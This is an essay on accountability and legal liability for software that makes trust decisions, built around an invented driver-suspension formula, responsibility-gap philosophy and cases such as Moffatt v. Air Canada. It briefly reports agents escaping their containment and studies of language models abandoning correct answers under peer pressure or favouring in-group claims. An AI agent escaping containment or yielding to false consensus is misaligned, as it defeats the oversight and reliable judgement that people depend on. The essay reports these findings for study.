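# Accountability for machines that decide about trust and action, and what explanations of their decisions can do

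## How a machine decides about trust, and what accountability requires

Software now makes many decisions about whom to trust. Banks use it to judge whether a card payment is genuine, email providers whether a message is spam, and ride-hailing companies whether a driver is cheating. The software then acts on its judgement by, for example, refusing the payment, hiding the message or suspending the driver. A trust decision is a judgement of this kind together with the action that follows from it. It is also an automated decision if it concerns a person and no human takes a meaningful part in it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are now also used to build autonomous agents, which are programs that receive a goal and choose their own steps, tools and actions to reach it. Agents constantly make trust decisions, many of them about other programs.

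Some of these decisions are wrong, and a person can lose a week's income or the use of a bank account as a result. That person will want to know why the decision was made, who answers for it and how to get it reversed. The developer, which built the system, and the deployer, which uses it on people, can each blame the other or the machine. Explanations have become the favoured remedy. Legislators oblige deployers to give reasons for certain automated decisions, and computer scientists have devised methods for generating them. Whether such reasons help to hold anyone to account depends on what accountability involves and what there is to explain in a trust decision.

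### Accountability as a relation

People use the word "accountability" for almost any virtue of an institution. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or, in some cases, a journalist.

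Accountability proceeds from informing to debating to judging. A press release does not qualify, because the company addresses it to nobody in particular and takes no questions on it. Publishing a system's source code falls short for much the same reason. Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite because it gives a forum information to work with, but no forum has to examine it. Consulting drivers before a system goes live does not qualify either, because accountability concerns past conduct.

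Scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of consequences. Bovens includes it, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, rather than its use, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The political scientist Jonathan Fox, as summarised by Cranefield and Oren, uses a similar scale. An institution that only gives access to information has "opaque" transparency. It has soft accountability if outsiders can also demand answers, and hard accountability only if somebody can sanction it or make it provide compensation. A driver who receives a letter of reasons with no address for a reply is at the bottom of this scale, even if the letter explains the decision well.

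Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, which are overseen by parliaments, courts and audit offices. His definition also applies to companies, since he allows the actor to be an organisation, but companies do not automatically have these forums. A driver has a forum only if legislation, a contract or the company's goodwill provides one.

### Blame and compensation are different matters

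Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it can exist without blame, as when a company owes compensation although everyone in it took care. Both differ from accountability. An engineer who carelessly introduces an error deserves some blame even if no forum ever asks about it. A manager may have to justify a suspension to an appeals panel that ends up approving it, and is then held accountable even though there is nothing to blame or compensate.

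The tests for blame and for liability differ too. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe two in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*. Attribution by intention requires that a party chose freely and actually knew the relevant facts, while attribution by negligence requires that the party caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. A company that never knew its system was suspending honest drivers may meet the test for negligence but not the one for intention.

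The meaning of "accountability" is not settled. Some of the work that Cranefield and Oren survey treats liability and responsibility as dimensions of accountability, and some philosophers use the word to name a theory of moral responsibility. It is useful to keep the three terms apart because a deployer can have a duty to explain, and to pay, whether or not any individual did something blameworthy. Confusing them makes it easy to conclude wrongly that if nobody is to blame for what the machine did, nobody has to answer for it.

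### What happens when the actor is software

If a driver tries to call the suspension program itself to account, some of Bovens's conditions are easily met. There is conduct, since a log can record that the program suspended her at a definite time. There can also be a forum, and it can judge the suspension wrong.

The obligation to explain is harder for a program to meet. Bovens wants an actor who feels obliged to come forward, but a program outputs whatever its developers arranged for it to output. It can provide information by listing the inputs it used, but it cannot justify them because it did not choose them. A language model, unlike a simple scoring program, can answer questions fluently, but fluency is no evidence that the answers match the computation. The requirement a program most plainly fails to meet is that the actor face consequences. The deployer can retrain the program or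 switch it off, which may well prevent the next mistake, but the program has no earnings, reputation or liberty to lose, so the prospect of consequences does not weigh on it as it would on an official.

Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful. They argue that a rational software agent would put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions, and they want agents that can both give and demand accounts. They illustrate this with an invented earthquake relief mission. A supply robot arrives hours late, and the human operator questions it. The robot had made way for a rescue robot and met an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new aerial survey because its rules allowed one only if the map was at least a day old. The operator shortens that limit to an hour and orders the mapping drones to fly more often, postponing their maintenance. Some days later several drones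 fail, and the operator's supervisor investigates.

The robots in this story give information and answer questions well, which improves the mission. But the supervisor's finding is about the operator, who had postponed the maintenance without consulting a technician. Software can explain a decision and be corrected, but the judgement falls on whoever set the rule.

So the actor has to be the developer, the deployer or somebody inside one of them, and the forum then faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people work on a policy that an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. He describes four ways for a forum to cope. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everything, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. The last is the fairest, but it requires the forum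 to trace who did what, which is unnecessary if it treats the organisation as a single actor. Software adds contributors from outside the organisation, including an outside developer and the passengers whose ratings feed the system. For a suspended driver, holding the company itself to account is usually the only practical course.

### A trust decision taken apart

A trust decision of the simple kind has four parts: data, a score, a threshold and an action. An invented model of driver suspension shows how they fit together. A ride-hailing company wants to catch drivers who inflate fares by taking detours. Its data about each driver are three yes-or-no facts, each worth 1 or 0. D is 1 if monitoring software has flagged a detour, R is 1 if passengers have given the driver a low rating, and N is 1 if the account is new. The score is

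Score = 10 + 30D + 10R + 40·D·N

and a score of 60 or more suspends the driver. The last term is an interaction: a new account adds 40 points when there is also a detour flag, and nothing otherwise. A driver with all three marks scores 10 + 30 + 10 + 40 = 90. Eight kinds of driver are possible.

| Detour flag (D) | Low rating (R) | New account (N) | Score | Threshold 60 | Threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
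| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | keeps working | keeps working |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | keeps working | keeps working |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | keeps working | suspended |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | keeps working | suspended |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | keeps working | suspended |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | keeps working | suspended |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 80 | suspended | suspended |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | suspended | suspended |

People made choices at every stage. The detour flag comes from another program, which may have no record that a road was closed. Someone picked the weights, or the past cases from which a program learned them. Someone decided that the action would be suspension rather than a warning or a phone call. The threshold is the choice that looks most like a technical setting, and the one where a value judgement is easiest to show.

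Read the score as a percentage chance of fraud, so that a driver who scores 40 has a probability p of 0.4 of being a cheat. Let W be the cost of suspending an honest driver and M the cost of leaving a cheat at work, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Suspension goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·W. Leaving the driver alone has an expected cost of p·M. Suspension is the cheaper course, or at least no dearer, when

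(1 − p)·W ≤ p·M, which is the same as p ≥ W / (W + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Elkan (2001) proved the general version, in which correct decisions may also have costs, in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a wrongful suspension costs the driver €600 in lost earnings and a missed fraud costs passengers and the company €400, the threshold is 600/1,000, or 60%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so €6,000 and €4,000 would also give 60%.

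If the company counts only €100 of the driver's €600 loss, perhaps because the rest never appears in its own books, the threshold falls to 100/500, or 20%. A low rating alone is then enough to suspend a driver, even though four out of five drivers with that rating are honest. With the full €600 counted, suspending one of them has an expected loss of 0.8 × €600 = €480, compared with 0.2 × €400 = €80 for leaving the driver at work. With only €100 counted, both expected losses are €80, and the rule suspends on a tie. The evidence about these drivers is the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because the company counts less of their loss.

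Leaving out the other party's loss is not unusual either. In Elkan's example, a bank that refuses a legitimate card payment loses $20 because the refusal annoys the customer, but the example does not count the customer's own loss. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses the full amount by approving one, and earns 2% by approving a legitimate payment. On those figures, the bank does best to refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes roughly 4%, so it will refuse many payments that are very probably legitimate. Elkan calls such a refusal rational, which it is for the bank.

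Richard Rudner made the general point long before, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists should demand stronger evidence before accepting a hypothesis when an error would have graver consequences. He wanted more certainty that a drug contained no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and leave others to act on them. That may let scientists avoid value judgements, and a developer who delivered only the score could perhaps also claim to have made no judgement about whose losses count. The ride-hailing company cannot make that claim, because it deploys the score and attaches a suspension to it.

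The arithmetic assumes that the score is a probability, and this assumption can fail even when the formula stays the same. Elkan shows how a correct probability shifts when fraud becomes more or less common. Suppose a developer builds a model in a city where one driver in five cheats, and the model correctly gives a certain driver a 60% chance of fraud. In a city where one driver in ten cheats, and cheats and honest drivers otherwise look the same as before, the correct figure for an identical driver is 40%. A company that uses the same model and threshold in the second city will suspend people who should keep working according to its own stated costs.

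### From a fixed rule to an agent

Anybody can copy the driver model, including its table, onto a card, but an autonomous agent has no such table. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026), prompted by reports of agents escaping their containment, describes the usual loop. A coordinating program accepts a request and gathers available information about the current situation. It sends both to a language model, with a list of available tools. The model returns text and proposed tool calls, which the coordinating program either carries out or rejects. The tools grant or refuse access and return results, which the program again accepts or rejects. The program then updates its picture of the situation and either answers the user or repeats the loop.

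Every handover in that loop is a trust decision. Suppose the ride-hailing company replaces its formula with an agent and tells it to stop fare fraud. The agent finds a detour flag and a message from the driver about a closed road. It must decide whether to believe her, whether to rely on a mapping service or on another company's agent that reports the road open, and then whether to suspend her at once or ask an employee. Nobody set a threshold for any of these decisions. Whatever serves as one is somewhere in the language model's parameters, its instructions and the text it is processing at that moment.

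Burgess proposes to assign responsibility by a "Downstream Principle": whoever receives an input is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused it. The coordinating program is responsible for acting on what the language model suggests, its owner is responsible for the program, and the end user is responsible for using the service. The principle helps identify where trust enters, but it is suitable for assigning responsibility only to parties who can refuse. It doesn't suit the suspended driver, who is downstream of everyone else and has no opportunity to refuse anything.

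Researchers have begun to measure how language models weigh what other agents assert. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When told that several other models all agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on questions of factual recall. The strongest published instruction to stand firm raised the share of correct answers they kept on the broad test by 7.9 percentage points, but when their peers were right, the share of mistakes they corrected fell by 15.3 points. The suspension threshold involves the same trade-off, because with the same evidence, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Reasoning before answering improved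 both figures, but only on subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves.

A model's trust in a claim also depends on who makes it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found that 12 open-weight models followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when its members had no label, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Even a meaningless division into "blue" and "green" produced the effect. When the models reasoned first, they followed the unlabelled majority only 6.7% of the time and most of the differences between groups disappeared, so the finding applies mainly to agents that answer without reasoning first.

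An agent may judge its partner's reliability well and still act badly on that judgement. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios, each requiring three successive decisions about relying on, checking or helping a partner. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got all three right in 96.9% of scenarios, and the weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, in 56.5%. In 32 scenarios where a check cost more than it could save, Claude Sonnet 5 still checked in 29. The scenarios spelled out the costs and the rules that determined whether partners succeeded or failed, which ordinary work seldom does. Sol's score is therefore good evidence that it can calculate, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a real driver's file.

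The error rate is less of a problem for accountability than the lack of a specific choice that someone can be asked to explain. If a system uses a threshold of 60, a forum can ask why, because some person or committee chose that number. But if an agent accepted a false report because the sender had the right label, nobody decided that it should, and the agent's log may show only that it accepted the report.

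### Opacity, and two ways for an explanation to be good

A system is opaque to a person who cannot work out how its inputs led to its output. Opacity depends on the person, and it has several causes. The driver model is opaque to the driver if the company keeps the formula secret, but the company's analyst can read it easily. Publishing the formula would remove that opacity, at least for readers comfortable with algebra. A large language model is opaque even to its own developers, who can see every parameter, because there are billions of them and none corresponds to a reason anyone would recognise.

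Opacity creates demand for post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a decision produced afterwards by a method separate from the one that made it. For example, a second program might write a letter summarising a driver's file. Because the method is separate, the explanation may not match how the decision was made. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the system's computation depended on. It is plausible if its readers find it convincing, and neither property guarantees the other.

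The driver with all three marks scores 90, above the suspension threshold of 60. A letter saying that the company suspended her because passengers rated her poorly would be plausible but unfaithful. The low rating added ten points to her score, but without it she would have scored 80 and the model would still have suspended her. A letter saying that a detour flag counts much more heavily against new accounts would be faithful, though it would sound arbitrary. She would have scored 50 with an older account and 20 without the flag, so either change would have prevented the suspension.

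If she believes the letter about ratings, she may spend weeks getting a few unfair reviews removed and still be suspended. The letter about the flag directs her to the right evidence, and if the road really was closed that day, she has a case. Neither letter explains why the threshold was 60. The formula doesn't contain the reason, so the people who decided how much of her €600 to count would have to justify it.

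## Whether anyone can be blamed for what an autonomous machine does

If someone set the driver model's threshold of 60 carelessly, that person deserves blame. Blame is harder to assign when the program learns. Suppose the company lets the program adjust its own weights every night from recent cases, and after some weeks the weight on a low rating has risen from 10 to 50. A driver whose only mark is a low rating now scores 10 + 50 = 60 and loses her work. Nobody chose the weight of 50, the developer supplied a sound learning method, and the company tested the program before using it. Blaming the program seems pointless. If her loss calls for blame but no human can fairly receive it, philosophers call the situation a responsibility gap.

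### The argument for a gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary rule that a machine's operator is responsible for the consequences when it works as specified, and its manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, whether written or understood, transfer control from the manufacturer to the operator because the operator then knows what the product will do.

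A machine that keeps learning in use does not fit this rule. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum overall, but could not have predicted this particular wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors in order to learn, and these are not product defects.

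The argument has four premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or control everything they do.
3. Some of what these machines do is harm that calls for blame.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.

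Some harms therefore warrant blame, even though nobody deserves it. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up autonomous machines, so he expected this responsibility gap to widen.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar view of autonomous weapons through a different argument. He imagines an airborne weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. The weapon has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow finds no satisfactory way to hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. He argues that an autonomous agent acts on its own ends, and that to this extent nobody else is responsible for its actions.

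Sparrow adds the premise that someone must be able to answer for each death in war, because killing people without such accountability treats them "like vermin". He tolerates the occasional accident for which nobody is responsible, but he thinks it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Requiring a human to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to abandon this requirement as battles get faster.

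Matthias's argument applies to far more software than Sparrow's. Sparrow's argument requires a machine with goals of its own, and he grants that weapons that only find their own way to a target raise no new problem. The suspension program pursues the company's goal, so Sparrow's reasoning about autonomy does not excuse the company, though Matthias's reasoning about prediction still might.

The fourth premise is the least disputed, and most of the debate is about the first two. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) compares blaming a computer to Xerxes whipping the sea for bad weather. Engineers can penalise a program for harmful actions during retraining, but Goetze likens this to retraining a dangerous dog, which changes the animal's behaviour without treating it as a member of the moral community. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann say that blame has no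 point unless its target can feel its effects in some way, and they think no existing machine can.

### Gaps that organisations make

People could escape blame for what computers did long before those computers used machine learning. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. The first is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also describes. The second is that people treat bugs as a natural hazard of software, so the harms they cause seem like bad luck. The third is that people blame the computer and then stop looking for a person who is responsible. The fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for what the products do.

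All four could protect the ride-hailing company even with its original, fixed formula. The analyst who picked the weights had no say in the detour flag, and the supplier of the flag calls the missing road closure a bug. Customer service says the system suspended her, and the supplier's licence excludes damages.

None of this amounts to a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, though, because there are people to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had made mistakes. Several people were morally responsible, and the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what. An investigation can resolve that difficulty, but it can't close a real responsibility gap, in which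 nobody is to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the single term hides several problems. They distinguish four:

- A culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame because nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their conduct to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from a machine.
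- A public accountability gap is the same failure in a public body. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not disclose why it had made mistakes.
- An active responsibility gap concerns the future. The people who build or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. An example is a manager who sincerely believes that limiting her product's ill effects is not her job.

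The distinction matters because one gap can exist without another. If the company sets the threshold at 20 by ignoring most of the driver's loss and then refuses to discuss it, she gets no explanation, but someone is plainly to blame. If the company discovers the weight of 50 and tells her exactly how it came about, she has an explanation, though perhaps nobody was at fault.

### Blame that lands on the nearest human

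People can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, according to Elish, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

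The usual test case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a pedestrian. A safety driver was on board to take over if necessary. Prosecutors charged her, but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's assessment of the risks and its supervision of its safety drivers.

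Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it is too simple to treat the safety driver as the only person in control. Uber had chosen to test features on a public road before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that both Uber and the authorities deserve some of the moral blame and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

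Elish's idea fits this case only in part. The safety driver was partly at fault, because her job was to watch the road and she was not doing it. But she was the only one prosecutors charged, and she had the least say over the car's design, the test programme and the staffing. People are poor at supervising a machine that nearly always works, and Uber could have known that when it gave one person the task. There was no responsibility gap in Tempe, because several parties could be blamed. A company that appoints a human supervisor therefore ensures that someone can be blamed, whether or not that person has much control.

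Matthias himself has come to think that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule" (The Irish Times, 2023).

### Whether there is a gap, and whether it would matter

Lauwaert and Oimann reject the first premise of the argument, at least as Matthias and Sparrow use it. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car at that moment, yet most people would hold him responsible because he knew that a seizure was possible and drove anyway. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot know which mistake it will make, but he knows that it may kill civilians. On this view, people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for the result, and a responsibility gap remains possible only where nobody foresaw or should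 have foreseen that kind of harm, or where another condition of responsibility fails.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers innocence from a lack of control, but it makes blame too easy to assign. Goetze recalls Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who does everything right and runs over a child who has darted into the road. Nobody thinks he deserves blame. Like the first driver, he could foresee that kind of accident, but he took an ordinary risk and the first driver took an unreasonable one. Blame for the drifting weight therefore depends on how carefully the company guarded against drift. If it let the program rewrite its own rules with nobody checking them, it resembles the first driver. If it set sensible limits and alarms that failed to catch the drift, it resembles the lorry driver, and there may be a real gap in responsibility.

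Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a note. He concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point" from responsibility for the executive's wait. The distinction is fair, but it does little to excuse the company. A suspended driver who learns that the company was reckless in using the program can blame the company, even if nobody intended her suspension in particular.

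Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He regards moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices rather than a single verdict. We demand reasons from people, judge what their conduct reveals about them, and try to change how they behave. Much of that can continue when a machine is involved. A forum can demand reasons from the deployer, and engineers can correct the program. Tigard is right that the other practices can continue when one of them has no target. But correcting a program is not blaming it, as Goetze points out, and a deployer can give excellent reasons for conduct that was not blameworthy. Tigard's argument therefore doesn't show that someone is always to blame.

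A responsibility gap occurs when nobody can be blamed for what a machine does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who worry about these gaps to explain when they occur and what is bad about them. He doubts that they would have terrible consequences or make a war unjust. He has a point, because people already live with harms for which nobody is to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept such harms from machines too, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows and falls fairly on each person.

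Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that there is no settled standard of reasonable precaution for AI. Engineers know roughly how much care a bridge requires, but there is no such agreement about self-adjusting programs, and leaving engineers to decide lets the profession judge itself. They also expect people who can reliably escape blame to take less care over safety. Having to pay compensation may not correct this, because a rich company can treat it as a running cost, and courts seldom punish risky behaviour that has not yet caused provable harm.

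The answer to Königs's challenge depends on the case. If the company pays the suspended driver in full, corrects the weight and has strong reasons to prevent the same mistake, it matters little that no one is to blame. It would matter much more if the system had suspended her because of her race, since a payment would not acknowledge that she had been wronged.

John Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) is about choices in which every option sacrifices something of moral importance, which burdens whoever decides. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. Danaher argues that letting a machine choose may spare people part of that burden, but only if they accept the gap that comes with it. This is plausible for the doctor. It has little bearing on fare fraud, where the company faces no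 tragic choice and wants others to bear a cost. Even in the hospital, someone has to decide that a choice is tragic enough to hand over, and that person should answer for doing so.

### Taking responsibility, and designing for it

Goetze accepts that sometimes nobody deserves blame for a harm, but argues that people can still have a responsibility to respond to it. If a small child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents are not guilty of it, but they are expected to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would misunderstand part of being a parent. Goetze calls this relation between parents and child moral entanglement. It exists where nobody can say exactly where one agent's influence ends and another's behaviour begins.

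Software developers are entangled with their systems in this way, because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training is finished. They therefore ought to apologise for the harm, compensate for it where they can, explain what happened and change the system. Refusing may itself be wrong, even though the original harm was nobody's fault.

The suspended driver would gain a good deal from this, since most of what she needs does not depend on anyone's guilt. But Goetze makes the duty stronger the more central the role is to a person's identity, so a developer who cares little about the job would seem to owe her less. He also addresses computing professionals, who can apologise and repair the program but usually can't reinstate a driver or pay her €600, so the duty has to fall on the company as well.

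Others want to prevent gaps through design. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical account with two conditions, tracking and tracing, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply to the four gaps. Tracking requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person understands what the system can and cannot do, knows they may have to answer for it, and can fulfil that role.

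On this version, a responsibility gap is a design fault that someone can find before any harm occurs. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of automated driving, the managers may be technically able to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, while the drivers have the motivation but lack the skill. A company that checked its staff against the tracing condition would notice this in advance. The tracking condition is harder to apply because someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant. With the threshold at 20, the suspension system responds perfectly to the reasons of a company that counts only €100 of a driver's loss. It fails the condition only if the driver's reasons are relevant too, which is disputed.

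Tracing also doesn't require anyone to explain the system's individual decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider such explanations neither necessary nor sufficient for closing the gaps. A commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon is to blame for the civilians it kills, even if no one understands how the weapon works.

### Giving the human in the loop the system's reasons

Baum and co-authors (2022) give explanations a larger role. They doubt that developers and buyers can often be blamed for a system's bad decision, since they may have had no way to foresee it or may have built or bought the best system available. They therefore want a human in the loop, meaning a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision.

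In one example, a personnel manager called Herbert uses a well-accredited hiring program. Because of a hidden bias, it ranks April, a Black woman, too low, and Herbert rejects her on its advice. He has no way of knowing that in rejecting her he is discriminating against her. He is therefore not directly responsible for the discrimination, since people are directly responsible for an act only under descriptions that they were in a position to know. His presence in the loop does not close the responsibility gap. If the program had given its reasons, he could have recognised the discrimination, or at least become suspicious on seeing that her university and postcode had weighed heavily.

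The second argument concerns disagreement. Suppose Herbert had placed April among the best three candidates and the program had not. Either he missed something or the program is wrong, and without the program's reasons he cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. If the two agree, he did not need the program. The argument is slightly overstated, because a good record in past disagreements would give him a sensible reason to defer to the program. But he could not learn from that record whether he was wronging April in particular, and his blame for discrimination depends on that.

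Baum and co-authors want the explanation to list the considerations behind the system's decision, with their strengths and roles. Suppose an employee must confirm each suspension under the original formula, and the program recommends suspending the driver with all three marks. The explanation should show her that the detour flag counts for 30 points, that a new account adds 40 only when there is a flag, and that the low rating counts for 10. She can then dispute a fact, for example because the road was closed, or a weight, for example because a new account should not more than double the effect of a flag. If she learned only that the program would not have recommended suspension had the account been older, she could not tell whether a new account counts against drivers by itself or only makes a flag worse.

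The argument first assumes that the explanation is faithful. Baum and co-authors say that an explanation must identify the information that actually contributed to the output, but they also accept approximations, such as a simpler model that gives much the same recommendations in similar cases. Such a model can match the recommendations while using different information. For example, a rule that gives 60 points for a detour flag on a new account, and nothing for anything else, suspends exactly the same drivers as the original formula with its threshold of 60. An employee who received that rule as the explanation would wrongly conclude that ratings played no part in the score. If a false explanation hides discrimination from her, she is as innocent as Herbert was without an explanation, and there is again a responsibility gap.

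It also assumes that she can use the explanation, which requires time to read it, enough knowledge to see what is suspicious in it, and the authority to refuse. If the company gives her the reasons but only ten seconds per case, it makes her easier to blame without giving her much more control, and she becomes a crumple zone like Elish's operators.

The argument does not apply where nobody reviews the individual case. Baum and co-authors accept this for some automated driving and weapons, where a person would have too little time to take over and understand why, and they allow that it may be right to leave those responsibility gaps open. They expect such exceptions to be few, but they may be common in trust decisions, because a bank has to approve or refuse a card payment while the customer waits, and an autonomous agent may accept or reject dozens of messages during one task. An explanation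 produced afterwards cannot give anyone the knowledge they lacked at the time, but it can change who is to blame for the next case. Once the company has learned from one suspended driver's file that the weight on ratings has drifted to 50, it can no longer plead ignorance when the program suspends another driver.

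## Whom the law holds liable when a machine acts on its own

The driver who lost her work because the weight on ratings drifted to 50 may never find anyone to blame, but she can still sue for her €600. A court can order the company to pay only if a rule connects her loss to a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can own money, sign contracts and be sued. Software is not a legal person, so either someone else is liable for what it does or nobody is.

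The law can hold someone liable without blaming them because liability has other purposes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened lawyers, officials and company representatives to study the question. Their discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), lists holding people to their obligations, compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct and leaving room for innovation as considerations. Compensation requires only a loss and someone who ought to bear it. Negligence does require fault, but a court decides fault by comparing what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done, so a manager who sincerely did her best can still fall short. Strict liability requires no fault, only proof that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, usually through some defect.

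A machine's autonomy complicates liability most when the claimant has to prove what somebody knew, foresaw or intended. A court can establish that a chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer without knowing how it produced that answer, but will find it much harder to decide who intended an action that no human chose or expected.

### When software speaks and signs for a company

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the same reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

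In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer brought a claim of negligent misrepresentation to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada answered that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

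Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal needed none, because a screenshot showed the chatbot's answer and the airline's own policy showed that it was wrong. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The mistake was also unusually easy to prove. A suspended driver has no such screenshot and would need evidence from inside the system.

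Software can also commit a company to a contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can bind its user even if no human reviewed the deal, as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. In the law of agency, however, an agent is a person whom somebody else, the principal, authorises to deal with others. A principal can sometimes escape a deal by showing that the agent had no authority to make it. That is harder for a company whose program exceeded its instructions, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument rather than an agent. The company that supplies the software can still be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant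 argue that a supplier of hiring software was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

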